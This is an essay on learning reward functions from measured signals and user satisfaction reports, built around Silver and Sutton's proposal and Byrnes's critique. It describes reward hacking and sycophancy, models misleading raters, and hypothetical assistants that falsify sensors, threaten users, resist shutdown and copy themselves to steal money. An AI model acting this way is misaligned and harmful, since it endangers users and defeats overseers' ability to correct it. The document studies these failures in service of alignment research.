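# Learning reward functions from measured signals and user reports on outcomes

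## Reward functions, measured signals and the problem of judging actions in advance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into that number. In chess the rule is easy to write, since a win scores and a loss does not. Most of what people want from a machine, such as better health or sound advice, has no built-in score, so somebody has to supply one. Developers of language models have largely relied on human opinion. People rate what the system produces, and training pushes the system towards whatever they rate highly. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton objected to this practice. They proposed building the reward from quantities measured in the world, such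 as steps walked or exam results, and using users' later reports to adjust how much each quantity counts. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what is wrong with ratings and what can go wrong with measurements.

### Reward and value in a fitness assistant

HeartSteps is a phone application that encourages people to walk. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a version built for a 90-day clinical trial with people with mildly raised blood pressure, who each wear a step-counting wristband. Five times a day, about two and a half hours apart, the program takes one of two actions, either sending a suggestion to be active or sending nothing. Its observations before each action are the user's location, the steps taken in the last half hour and on the previous day, the temperature, and how active the user has been around that time of day over the past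 week. It sends nothing if the sensors indicate that the user may be driving. The reward is the logarithm of the steps taken in the half hour after the action, so a rise from 200 steps to 400 counts as much as a rise from 2,000 to 4,000.

The program learns from data when a suggestion will work. Its first estimates come from an earlier study that sent suggestions at random to 37 sedentary adults, and it revises them each night using the user's own data. Every decision remains partly random, because a program that only repeated what had worked so far would collect no data on whether something else worked better.

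There is a difficulty with the half-hour reward. A suggestion tends to raise the step count now and to make the user less responsive later, so a program that looked only thirty minutes ahead would send too many. Reinforcement learning handles such delays with a value function, a learned estimate of all the reward still to come from a given situation. Formally it is the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

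where the Rs are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. HeartSteps uses a simplified substitute. It keeps a running "dosage" of recent suggestions, which it multiplies by 0.95 at each decision time and raises by 1 if a suggestion has gone out since the last one. After a week about a sixth of a single suggestion's weight is left. From the dosage the program estimates what one more message would cost in future steps, and the more probable it is that the immediate gain exceeds this cost, the likelier the program is to send the message.

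The designers write the reward function, and the system learns from experience a value function that predicts reward. Because the reward comes only after an action, a system that plans ahead has to judge actions by the reward it predicts, which may differ from the reward it then receives.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A wristband can deliver a number every half hour. No instrument does the same for a clear explanation or a well-executed backflip. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by learning the reward function from people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip they preferred. They then fitted a neural network, the reward model, to these choices by means of the formula

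P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the network predicts for the two clips. A lead of one point thus corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the clip. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot on the predicted reward while further comparisons came in and refined the prediction. The method is cheap in human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one evaluator's attention, against some 70 hours of simulated practice. With language models the procedure is much the same, except that people compare written answers.

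### The judgement problem

The reward model captures what people approve of, so a goal specified this way inherits people's errors, limits and openness to being misled. This is the judgement problem, and it has three parts that call for different remedies.

Silver and Sutton worry that raters miss good actions they do not understand. They use "prejudgement" for the practice of having an expert decide whether a piece of health advice, a lesson or a proposed experiment is good before anyone has acted on it. The reward then depends on the expert's forecast of the consequences rather than the consequences themselves. In their view this usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", since a strategy that the rater undervalues cannot earn a high reward, however well it would have worked. They contrast this with AlphaZero, which learned board games from the results of its own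 play and found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. If grandmasters had scored each move before seeing its results, some of those strategies would presumably have scored badly.

The argument seems right, but the ceiling is not simply the rater's own level of skill. People can often recognise a good result that they could not produce, and Christiano and colleagues designed their method for such tasks. OpenAI reported that systems trained without access to a video game's score played well, sometimes at a superhuman level, and sometimes did better than systems trained on the score. But those raters watched clips of what the system had done, so they could see, for example, whether a car had crashed. A doctor who rates a paragraph of advice does not see how the patient is doing three months later. The ceiling should therefore matter most where the consequences come long after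 the rating, as they do in most of Silver and Sutton's own examples (health, education, science).

Raters also make the opposite error and approve bad actions that look good. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. Errors in judging text are harder to fix. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words and fragments of words), with a language model's argument for one of the answers at hand. Even before the model had gone through RLHF, the evaluators were wrong about 40% of the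 time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three minutes is very little for a passage of that length, but raters in practice are usually short of time as well.

A rater's occasional mistake does limited harm by itself, but a system trained on such mistakes learns to produce more of whatever the rater wrongly approved. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Idealised training takes the probability that the model gave each answer before RLHF, multiplies it by exp(βr), where r is the answer's learned reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when exp(βr) is larger, on average, for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When training is weak, it is enough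 for agreeing answers to have a higher average reward.

Suppose that a model endorses a false claim in 30 per cent of its answers and that, because raters like agreement, every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. The share of agreeing answers then rises to 54 per cent with β = 1 and to 76 per cent with β = 2. This can happen even if no rater prefers falsehood. If the model had never endorsed the claim, training would have had nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward gaps of this kind were common and that they shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tried.

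It is less settled whether ordinary RLHF goes further and makes models better at misleading the people who check them. Wen and colleagues reported that it does. In their three set-ups, evaluators' approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points while correctness hardly changed. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code. In the question-answering task, the program had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not see the passage, so the model could learn little except how to be persuasive. When they fixed this and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups, and without human evaluators,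 so their result does not refute the original finding in general, but it does make the published effect sizes hard to rely on. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this has already happened in deployed systems, where the feedback came from users rather than hired annotators.

### Three sources of reward

The fitness assistant could get its reward in several ways. A physiologist could make an advance judgement, marking each suggestion as good or bad before it goes out. The wristband could count the steps that follow. Or the user could report how things went, in the evening or at the end of the month.

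A step count is a grounded signal, a quantity measured in the world after an action. Silver and Sutton argue that such signals are plentiful once a system has access to the world. Their examples include error rates, exam results, crop yields, profits and energy consumption. For a broad goal such as getting fitter, they imagine a reward that combines heart rate, sleep duration and steps.

An outcome report is what the user says afterwards about how an action turned out. Such reports overlap with grounded signals, since Silver and Sutton count as grounded a person's report of how tasty a cake was, how tiring some exercise was or how badly a headache hurts. These are measurements of a sort, with the person as the instrument. Unlike advance judgements, they are made after the outcome, so someone who has eaten the cake knows how it tastes, while an expert reading the recipe can only guess. Silver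 and Sutton predict that rewards of this kind will eventually produce better assistance than an expert's prejudgement, but they give no experiment comparing the two. An outcome report is still a person's judgement, and that person may be mistaken about why a headache went away or whether a month of exercise did any good.

### Why a measured signal is not enough

A reward based on steps alone, with no input from people, would rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is really wanted. The trial's participants wanted to be healthier, and steps are a convenient sign of that, but an imperfect one even when nobody interferes with the count. Liao and colleagues note that the wristband counts some incidental hand movements as steps, and a step count also leaves out swimming.

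The problem is worse when a system can interfere with the measurement. Byrnes (2025) points out in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a system rewarded for the steps on a tracker could earn a high reward by taking the tracker off its owner and attaching it to a paint shaker. HeartSteps cannot do this because it can only choose whether to send a message. This becomes possible as assistants gain more ways to act, and Silver and Sutton envision agents that act on their own in the world over long periods.

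Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. Among people who wear a tracker out of curiosity, a high step count is decent evidence of an active life. If an insurer paid a bonus for every thousand steps, the count would be worse evidence, because some customers would find it easier to shake their wrists than to walk. The law also holds for opinions. Wen and colleagues apply it to human approval, which becomes a less accurate evaluation when a system optimises for it.

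Specification gaming happens when a system gets a high reward in a way its designer did not want. In a standard example from the video game Coast Runners, the designers wanted a boat to complete the course, but the score also rewarded hitting targets, so the boat went in circles hitting the same ones. The reward function worked as written, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to reward.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure that can occur even when the reward function is exactly right. The learned value function matches the reward in situations met during training but differs from it in new ones. In Byrnes's clearest example, many people who have never tried an addictive drug refuse it because they expect addiction to be bad for them, even though the brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug. They forgo that reward because of their learned values. Most of us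 are glad of this, but a designer who had built people to pursue that reward would count it as a failure. Better signals alone would not prevent goal misgeneralisation, because the error is in the prediction and not in what the signals measure.

Silver and Sutton do not assume that a single signal is enough for a general-purpose assistant, so they use the user's reports to adjust the combination of signals when it goes wrong. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, and they concede that it carries "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The proposal moves human judgement from before the action to after it. Does adjusting measured signals with outcome reports avoid the judgement problem, or does the problem recur in the reports? If a user's satisfaction is also only a proxy, for health or for a command of Spanish, what could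 correct it?

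## The case for letting user reports tune a reward built from measured signals

Silver and Sutton describe their proposal in less than a page of an essay written as a chapter for an MIT Press book. They call it a sketch, allow that other approaches may work too, and give no equations or experiments. Both can be found in research on systems in which one learning process chooses the reward for another, which researchers, including Silver, have studied since at least 2009.

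### From a stated goal to a reward

Silver and Sutton start from "reward is enough", an idea they defended in 2021 with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. The idea is that pursuing a single simple reward very effectively in a complicated world may be sufficient to produce broad intelligence, because success would take so many different skills. But such an agent would be hard to direct. Someone who wants to learn Spanish has no use for a system trained to maximise crop yields, however intelligent it is.

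Silver and Sutton propose letting the user's goal determine which signals count. The reward function is a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and returns a single number, the reward. Since the conversation is part of the input, one network could score a fitness assistant on its mixture of signals and a Spanish tutor on exam results, without anyone writing a new reward function for each. They don't say how the network would first learn which signals suit which goal. A language model could probably make a sensible first guess, and the rest of the proposal is a way to improve it.

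Users improve the reward by reporting, during the learning process, how satisfied they are. In Google DeepMind's *Is Human Data Enough?*, a podcast episode from April 2025, Silver gave the example of someone who wants to be healthier. The system might first base the reward on resting heart rate, then add anxiety when the user says she cares about that too. User reports can both change how much an existing signal counts and add a signal that nobody had thought to include.

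Users report outcomes far less often than a system can measure signals. HeartSteps makes 450 decisions in 90 days and records a step count after each, while a user who reported once a month would supply three reports in that time. Silver and Sutton hope that these few reports can steer what the system learns from the many measurements. Ordinary RLHF also uses a little human feedback to guide a lot of training, but it needs raters who can recognise good behaviour, whereas this user only has to know whether she feels better.

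This is how the scheme is supposed to let the assistant perform better than it could if its decisions were judged in advance. The assistant might discover that a particular user walks more over a week if it leaves her alone on Mondays and Tuesdays. A physiologist who scored each decision in advance would probably give the silence a low score. But the step counter would record the extra walking, and the user would report at the end of the month that it had gone well, even if nobody understood why the silence worked.

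This approach also allows for plans that pay off slowly. Silver and Sutton imagine agents that learn over months or years in one continuous stream, and point out that a single step in a good plan may bring no immediate benefit or even do some harm. For example, a language tutor might make a student speak badly in public for a month. Someone rating those lessons one at a time might well prefer an easier tutor, but the year-end exam counts in favour of the whole sequence.

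### Paperclips and correction by trial and error

Silver and Sutton also make a more ambitious claim about safety, that a misaligned reward can often be corrected in small steps by trial and error. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a powerful machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns everything within reach into paperclips. Silver and Sutton argue that the kind of reward function they propose could change in response to "indications of human concern" long before that point.

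Silver made the argument more fully on the podcast, after his interviewer, Hannah Fry, noted that a system told to minimise a person's resting heart rate could do so by bringing it to zero. Silver answered that people should have input into the choice of signals, so that a user who starts to feel uncomfortable can say so. He argued that if the overall goal is to support people's well-being, and the system can read their signs of distress and happiness, it will stop maximising paperclips when this begins to upset people and optimise a different combination of signals. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

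I think the argument's main strength is that it drops the thought experiment's assumption of a fixed goal. The paperclip machine is dangerous because its goal is both foolish and fixed. Designers often choose a foolish goal at first, as with the racing boat that went in circles, but they usually notice and change it. Silver and Sutton's scheme would make such changes a routine part of learning, so a bad weight would do damage only until users complained and the system responded.

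Fry's example is harder for the scheme than Bostrom's, because a user whose heart has stopped cannot report it. User reports can correct the reward only if the user feels discomfort well before disaster and the system gives that discomfort enough weight. How often that happens is an empirical question and depends on how fast the system acts. Byrnes objects more fundamentally that, whatever signals the reward combines, a capable enough system would find ways to earn it that its designers never wanted.

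Silver and Sutton do not present the scheme as a complete answer. They acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which do not think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also describe two further advantages. An agent that keeps learning can adjust when the world changes, for instance in a pandemic or after hardware fails, while a fixed system would carry on as before. Learning from physical experience also takes time, as a drug trial does, and they suggest that such delays may limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. The same delays would slow the correction of a bad reward, though, if users have to wait for the consequences before reporting them.

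Silver has since left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*). In an interview for WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he based his hopes for safety on simulation instead. If agents grow up in simulated worlds, he said, their makers can observe how they treat others, including less intelligent agents. This would fit well with the earlier proposal, since a bad reward in a simulation would harm nobody and its designers could correct it thousands of times. But the satisfaction reports would then have to come from simulated users, and the resulting weights would only be as good as the simulation of what people like.

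### One reward or two

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton note that one can also treat the human feedback as the agent's only real reward. Steps, sleep and heart rate then make up an intrinsic reward, which the agent constructs and pursues because doing so helps it get good feedback. Silver and Sutton cite 2004 work by Chentanez, Barto and Singh on intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning. Similarly, a student who wants to talk to her Spanish in-laws might set herself vocabulary tests. She cares about the scores while she is studying, but she will drop the tests if they don't help with conversation.

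The footnote matters because the system's incentives depend on how the reward is adjusted. A developer could run the adjustment as a separate procedure that reads the users' reports and changes the weights, then train the system on the resulting reward. A system trained this way to increase steps has no incentive of its own to influence what the user writes at the end of the month. Alternatively, the agent could build its own intermediate rewards in order to maximise the reports. The reports are then its goal, and anything that raises them serves that goal, whether or not the user is better off. The formulas below are the same in both cases, and Silver and Sutton do not say which arrangement they prefer.

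### The two levels in symbols

Let w stand for the weights and r_w for the reward function that they define. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. The inner level takes the weights as given and looks for the policy that collects the most r_w. The outer level gives each choice of weights a score,

J(w) = E[report | policy trained on r_w]

where E stands for the expected, or average, value, and it looks for the weights with the highest score. The weights do not appear in the report, and the user may never have heard of them. They affect the report only by changing what the system learns to do.

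A small example makes this concrete. A user has a limited amount of energy to divide between activity, a, and sleep, s, both measured on some convenient scale. The limit is

a² + s² ≤ 100

so she can have 10 of one and none of the other, or something in between. The reward is wa + (1 − w)s. Her report at the end of the month will be 0.6a + 0.8s, so she cares somewhat more about sleep, but the system does not know this. For simplicity, suppose that the assistant has complete control over how she divides her energy.

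The inner problem has an exact solution. The best policy for a given w sets

a = 10w / √(w² + (1 − w)²) and s = 10(1 − w) / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

which uses up all the energy and divides it in the proportion w to 1 − w. Putting these values into the report gives J(w), and differentiating gives the slope:

dJ/dw = 10(0.6 − 1.4w) / (w² + (1 − w)²)^(3/2)

Suppose the designers guessed w = 0.8, which makes activity count four times as much as sleep. The slope there is about −9.27, so a lower w would produce better reports. Gradient ascent adds 0.02 times the slope to w, then retrains the policy and repeats.

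| | w | Activity | Sleep | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' guess | 0.80 | 9.70 | 2.43 | 7.76 |
| After one step | 0.61 | 8.47 | 5.31 | 9.33 |
| After two steps | 0.48 | 6.76 | 7.37 | 9.95 |
| Best possible | 0.43 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 |

Two corrections recover almost all of what the user lost to the bad guess. At w = 0.48 the weight is still visibly wrong, but the user loses only 0.05 of a point, so further corrections would add little. A rough set of weights may be good enough when the signals are the right ones and the user's reports are accurate.

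Reweighting cannot make up for a missing signal. Suppose that the wristband in the example does not measure sleep. The reward is then wa, and for every positive w the best policy is all activity and no sleep, for a report of 6. The monthly reports would stay poor however w was adjusted. In Silver's story about anxiety, the system avoids this problem by adding a new signal. Somebody, or some part of the system, has to work out from a low satisfaction score that the missing quantity is anxiety (or sleep, or time with friends) and find a way to measure it. This is much harder than changing a number, and a network that can read the user's own words would have an advantage over a list of weights.

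A weighted sum can also fail to produce the balance a user wants when the trade-off between signals curves inwards. In the example, the possible combinations of activity and sleep form a region that bulges outwards, so every balance between the two can be produced by some weight. If the limit were instead √a + √s ≤ √10, mixing the two would reduce their total. The system would then choose either all activity or all sleep at almost any weight, and would never choose an even mixture. A user who wanted some of each could not get it by adjusting w. A neural network could in principle represent her preference, since it does not have to add the signals up, but it has many more parameters for the reports to tune.

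### Why the outer gradient is expensive

The fitness example is easy because a formula gives the trained policy for every w. A real policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and training finds them by trial and error. Write G(θ, w) for the total reward that the policy collects on average, U(θ) for the average report that it produces, and θ*(w) for the parameters that training arrives at. By the chain rule,

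dJ/dw = (dθ*/dw)ᵀ ∇U(θ*)

The gradient ∇U describes how the reports would respond to small changes in behaviour. The system can estimate it without any theory of what the user likes, by varying its actions at random and noting which variations come before better reports. The other factor, dθ*/dw, describes how the outcome of training would change if the weights changed slightly. At the end of successful training no small change in θ increases the reward, so ∂G/∂θ = 0. If this is still to hold after a small change in w, then

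dθ*/dw = −(∂²G/∂θ²)⁻¹ ∂²G/∂θ∂w

The inverse is hard to compute. For a policy with a million parameters, ∂²G/∂θ² is a matrix with a trillion entries, which the system can only estimate from samples of its own behaviour. The formula also assumes that training has finished, so training has to finish again after each change in the weights.

Researchers have several ways of avoiding the full calculation. Some keep the formula but approximate the effect of the inverse by a series of simpler multiplications, so that they never have to write the table down. Others look only a short way ahead. They ask how the weights would affect the next training step (or the next few) and ignore the rest. If the reward is a weighted sum of signals, and training moves the parameters by α times the gradient of the reward, this gives

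dJ/dwᵢ ≈ α ∇U · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the direction in which the policy would have to change to increase signal i. The product is positive when the two directions roughly agree. In plain words, a signal gains weight if the change in behaviour that increases it would also improve the reports.

This shortcut is a form of meta-gradient, a technique Silver helped develop. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver used it in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to tune γ, the weight on future reward, while a system was still learning to play Atari video games. Because the shortcut looks only one training step ahead, it gives too little weight to activities whose benefits come later. An hour of grammar practice, for example, may do nothing for a student's satisfaction this week but a lot for it next spring.

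Better engineering has made longer calculations practical. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) changed the order in which a computer works out these nested derivatives, which cut memory use by more than a factor of ten in some set-ups. One can also avoid the derivatives and treat training as a black box, by training one policy on each of several reward functions and keeping the reward whose policy scores best. This is simple and makes few assumptions, but it requires a full training run for every candidate reward.

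### Rewards that serve another goal

A system can sometimes do better with a reward that differs from what its designers want. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) explains why. It distinguishes the reward that guides an animal's learning from the animal's evolutionary fitness, and defines the optimal reward function as the one that gives the highest expected fitness when a particular learner is trained on it in a particular range of environments. This is the two-level formula with fitness in place of the user's report.

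In one experiment, a simulated animal lived on a small grid with two boxes, and its fitness depended only on how much it ate. In one version, the boxes contained no food during the first half of the animal's life. Of the many reward functions tested, the best one rewarded the animal for opening boxes as well as for eating. Opening an empty box did nothing for fitness, but an animal that had learned the habit was ready when food appeared.

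Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an ideal agent, with unlimited foresight and computing power, would do best if its designers gave it their own goal as its reward. Real agents are limited, and a different reward can make up for a particular limitation. For example, the penalty HeartSteps puts on each message makes up for a reward that covers only half an hour. An outer level with access to users' reports might have learned to add such a penalty on its own.

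Later experiments tested whether an outer level could tell good hints from bad ones. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied the extra rewards that designers often add to guide a learner towards a distant goal. In one task, the system had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The true reward was sparse, and the designers' hint was a small bonus for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole was leaning. The outer level learned how much weight to give the hint in each situation, and it was scored only on the true reward. When the hint was useful, the system learned to exploit it. When the hints were unhelpful, the outer level learned to ignore them, and in some cases it reversed their sign, which made them useful. The paper reports similar results for simulated robots that learn to move.

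Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) continued in this direction in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*. Their outer level blends the designers' hints with the task's own reward and uses the implicit formula for dθ*/dw given above. They tested hints ranging from helpful to harmful, on problems from small grids to the control of a simulated robot with many joints. Adding a bad hint directly to the reward often misled the system. The learned blend consistently performed well, even with poor hints. It could also compensate for biases in the learning algorithm, as Sorg and colleagues would have predicted.

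These results support the central mechanism of Silver and Sutton's proposal. If the outer score is right, an outer level can detect a misleading signal and reduce its influence without being told which signal it is. A step counter attached to a paint shaker is like a misleading hint in these experiments. But the experiments' outer score was guaranteed to be right because it was the task's own reward, and the program could compute it as often as needed.

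This is true of most of the field. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh, Silver and colleagues used an outer level to learn a reward function over many simulated lifetimes, and here too the outer score was the known return in the game. In one small world, objects varied in value from one life to the next. The learned reward led the agent to try the uncertain objects early in life and then keep to the ones that had proved worthwhile. It also transferred to agents that learned differently, which suggests that a reward can carry knowledge about what to pursue separately from knowledge about how to pursue it. This finding is useful for Silver and Sutton because a reward tuned with one generation of assistant might not have to be relearned for the next.

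More recent methods have mostly made the outer level more powerful without changing what it is scored on. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had a language model write reward functions as code, trained simulated robots on them, and gave the results back to the model so that it could write better ones. The rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks, as judged by each task's built-in measure of success. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, adjusted the weights of several rewards while training a language model on them, and showed that changing weights can reach combinations that fixed weights miss. This is close to the adjustment Silver and Sutton have in mind, but the scores come from automatic measures of the model's answers, not from people who later used those answers.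 In 2025 Junhyuk Oh, who according to Kahn will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. In that work, the outer level changes the learning rule rather than the reward.

### When the score is a person's report

A program can compute a game score millions of times, instantly and without error. A satisfaction report comes perhaps once a month. It depends partly on things unrelated to the assistant, and it reflects decisions the assistant made weeks earlier.

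Suppose that in the fitness example nobody knows the formula for the slope. The system has to discover by experiment whether w should go up or down, so it tries 0.75 for some months and 0.85 for others. The true average report is 8.22 at 0.75 and 7.30 at 0.85, but individual reports vary by about a point either way (a standard deviation of 1) because of things like a cold or a bad week at work. Comparing one report from each setting would give the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Reducing that to one time in forty takes about nine reports for each setting, so with monthly reports the system would need about eighteen months to settle the direction of its first step.

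Later steps need even more reports. At w = 0.48, the same comparison, with settings 0.05 to either side, needs about 200 reports for each setting. The user can skip the last step, because there is little left to gain by then. The first step is more worrying, because a bad reward does most of its harm there.

The obvious remedy is to pool reports from many users. A company with ten thousand users could compare two settings in a month. The weights would then suit the average user, and how much each user loses would depend on how much people differ. If half the users report 0.6a + 0.8s and the other half 0.8a + 0.6s, the best common weight is 0.5, and everyone reports 9.90 instead of 10, a difference nobody would notice. If instead half the users care only about activity and half only about sleep, the common weight is still 0.5, but everyone's report drops to 7.07. A sensible system would probably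 start from the pooled weights and let each user's own reports adjust them gradually, as HeartSteps does with its estimates.

There is also a more economical way to use a single user's reports, which is to predict them from the signals. Suppose that the user's report is pa + qs, with p and q unknown. In the first two rows of the table the activity and sleep figures are known, so the reports give two equations:

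9.70p + 2.43q = 7.76

8.47p + 5.31q = 9.33

The solution is p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, and the system can go directly to the best weight after two months. With noisy reports it would need more months, but each new report would improve the estimate, and old reports would remain useful after the weights had changed. But even without noise, three reports can determine at most three such numbers. A large neural network tuned on one person's monthly reports alone would have far more parameters than the reports could determine.

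The fitted formula is the same general kind of reward model as in RLHF, but it predicts how satisfied people were with an outcome rather than whether they approved of an answer. If the measured signals determine the user's satisfaction and the system is good at maximising its reward, the formula is already the best reward and the second level adds nothing. The second level is worth adding when the learner is limited, as in the experiments with boxes and food. It also helps when the formula is reliable only for the kinds of month it was fitted to, because the system can train on the formula, see what the user then reports, and correct the formula.

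Some systems already put people in charge of the outer level. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that starts with a reward function that omits something the user cares about. The system trains on it, the user marks what is wrong in examples of the resulting behaviour, and the next round of training includes a correction based on those marks. The user can also explain a complaint, which the system then extends to similar cases so that the user doesn't have to mark each one. This repaired the faulty reward in three test environments. An explanation conveys far more than a satisfaction score, which suggests that Silver and Sutton's scheme would do better if users said what went wrong instead of only giving a number.

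In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) combined human feedback with reward functions written by a language model. The tasks were driving a simulated car, making a humanoid robot walk and manipulating objects with a robot hand. People can usually recognise good behaviour in such tasks but find it hard to define. The language model writes a population of reward functions, and REvolve trains a separate policy on each. People compare videos of the policies, and the language model then combines and modifies the reward functions that did well, guided by the viewers' comments. Policies trained on the final rewards outperformed those from competing methods, including some that used no human feedback.

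Of the work described here, these two systems are the closest to what Silver and Sutton propose, because people judge the behaviour that a reward produces and their judgement changes the reward. But the people in these studies are observers who can see at once whether a car took a corner well, as Christiano and colleagues' raters could with clips of backflips. The user of a health assistant reports on her own life after a month of living with its advice. She has information that no observer has, but she also has to work out how much of a good or bad month was due to the assistant.

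## The case that every reward of this kind can be gamed

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI systems will probably learn by reinforcement. But in his April 2025 reply to their essay, he argued that their scheme would produce a machine that is indifferent to whether its users live or die and cooperates only as long as it benefits from doing so.

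### The argument in steps

1. A system that plans well will find whatever behaviour earns the most reward, whether or not its designers had that behaviour in mind.
2. For each grounded signal, the behaviour that earns the most is harmful.
3. A user's feedback is one more signal, and a system can raise that by harmful means too.
4. Choosing weights only picks one reward function out of a family, and every member of the family rewards harmful behaviour.
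5. People could correct the reward once they saw the results, but a system that plans well enough will foresee this and prevent it.

The first step of the argument is widely accepted. Van Roy (2025) introduces it in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter.

Byrnes supports the claim about measured signals with Silver and Sutton's own examples. A fitness assistant rewarded for heart rate, sleep and steps could force its user to exercise forever by threatening to kill her, and stop her from switching it off. It could also drug her to improve the sleep figure. A system with five years to raise a student's Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner, or it could make copies of itself and steal money around the world in case it needed to pay for tutors. Money,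 extra copies and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, a point known as instrumental convergence.

Silver's answer to such cases was that users can say when they feel uncomfortable. Byrnes replies that a system could get better feedback by forcing people to give it, or by changing the people. He then considers the two-level version, in which feedback sets the weights on, say, 100 measured quantities. He calls the possible reward functions "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if they are all dangerous, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

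### Why new weights may not help

Take again the user with a limited amount of energy to divide between activity, a, and sleep, s, and an assistant whose reward is wa + (1 − w)s. As long as the assistant works honestly, the most it can earn is between 7 and 10 points, depending on w. Now suppose that it learns to falsify both readings and can set each of them to 100. Falsifying earns

100w + 100(1 − w) = 100

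at every w from 0 to 1. The user gets no help and reports 0 at the end of the month, whatever the weights are. The outer level then has nothing to go on, because J(w) is flat and its slope is zero everywhere.

Adding the user's report to the reward can make honest help earn more than falsification. Suppose each point she reports adds v points to the assistant's reward. At the best weight, w = 0.43, honest help earns about 7 points from the signals and 10v from her report, so it beats falsification, which earns 100, once v is above about 9.3. But if the assistant can also threaten her into reporting 10, then falsifying and threatening together earn 100 + 10v, which is more than honest help earns at any v.

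The argument fails if the harmful plan lowers even one signal that the system cannot raise again, provided that signal has enough weight in the reward. Byrnes does not prove that no such signal exists. He offers to find the flaw in any proposed reward function, which is a fair challenge, but it leaves his claim resting on the failure of the proposals so far. A general result would require knowing how similar two goals must be before a system can safely maximise one in place of the other, a question posed in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*.

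### How much depends on capability

A messaging program like HeartSteps could not force anyone onto a treadmill, whatever weights its reward used. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a student used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program that played five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. The program won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed. Its objective included no penalty for hurting people, but it had no means of hurting anyone. The claim that every member of the family is bad is therefore about what these rewards would favour if the system had enough options, and Silver and Sutton's assistants would have a great many.

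A system with many options might still search them badly and never find the harmful plan. Byrnes answers that an agent can be dangerous without being a perfect maximiser. Ruthless people make mistakes and want inconsistent things, but they are still dangerous because they don't care what happens to others. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on what an imperfect learner ends up wanting. Finding that out takes experiments, whereas one can work out on paper what maximises a reward function, as in the example above.

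Short horizons help too. Byrnes accepts that an assistant with the goal of improving someone's fitness over the next hour would have less reason to seize power. It could still attach the step counter to a paint shaker, which takes a minute, but a five-year campaign of theft would be pointless. However, a short horizon also rules out good long-term plans. If each day's reward counts for 90 per cent of the previous day's, a reward a month away counts for about 4 per cent of one today, and a tutor would have little reason to put a student through a month of speaking bad Spanish to prepare for the exam. Like Silver and Sutton, Byrnes thinks long-term goals are probably necessary for the most capable systems, though he regrets this. He finds MONA, a Google DeepMind method that combines short horizons with approval in advance, too limiting.

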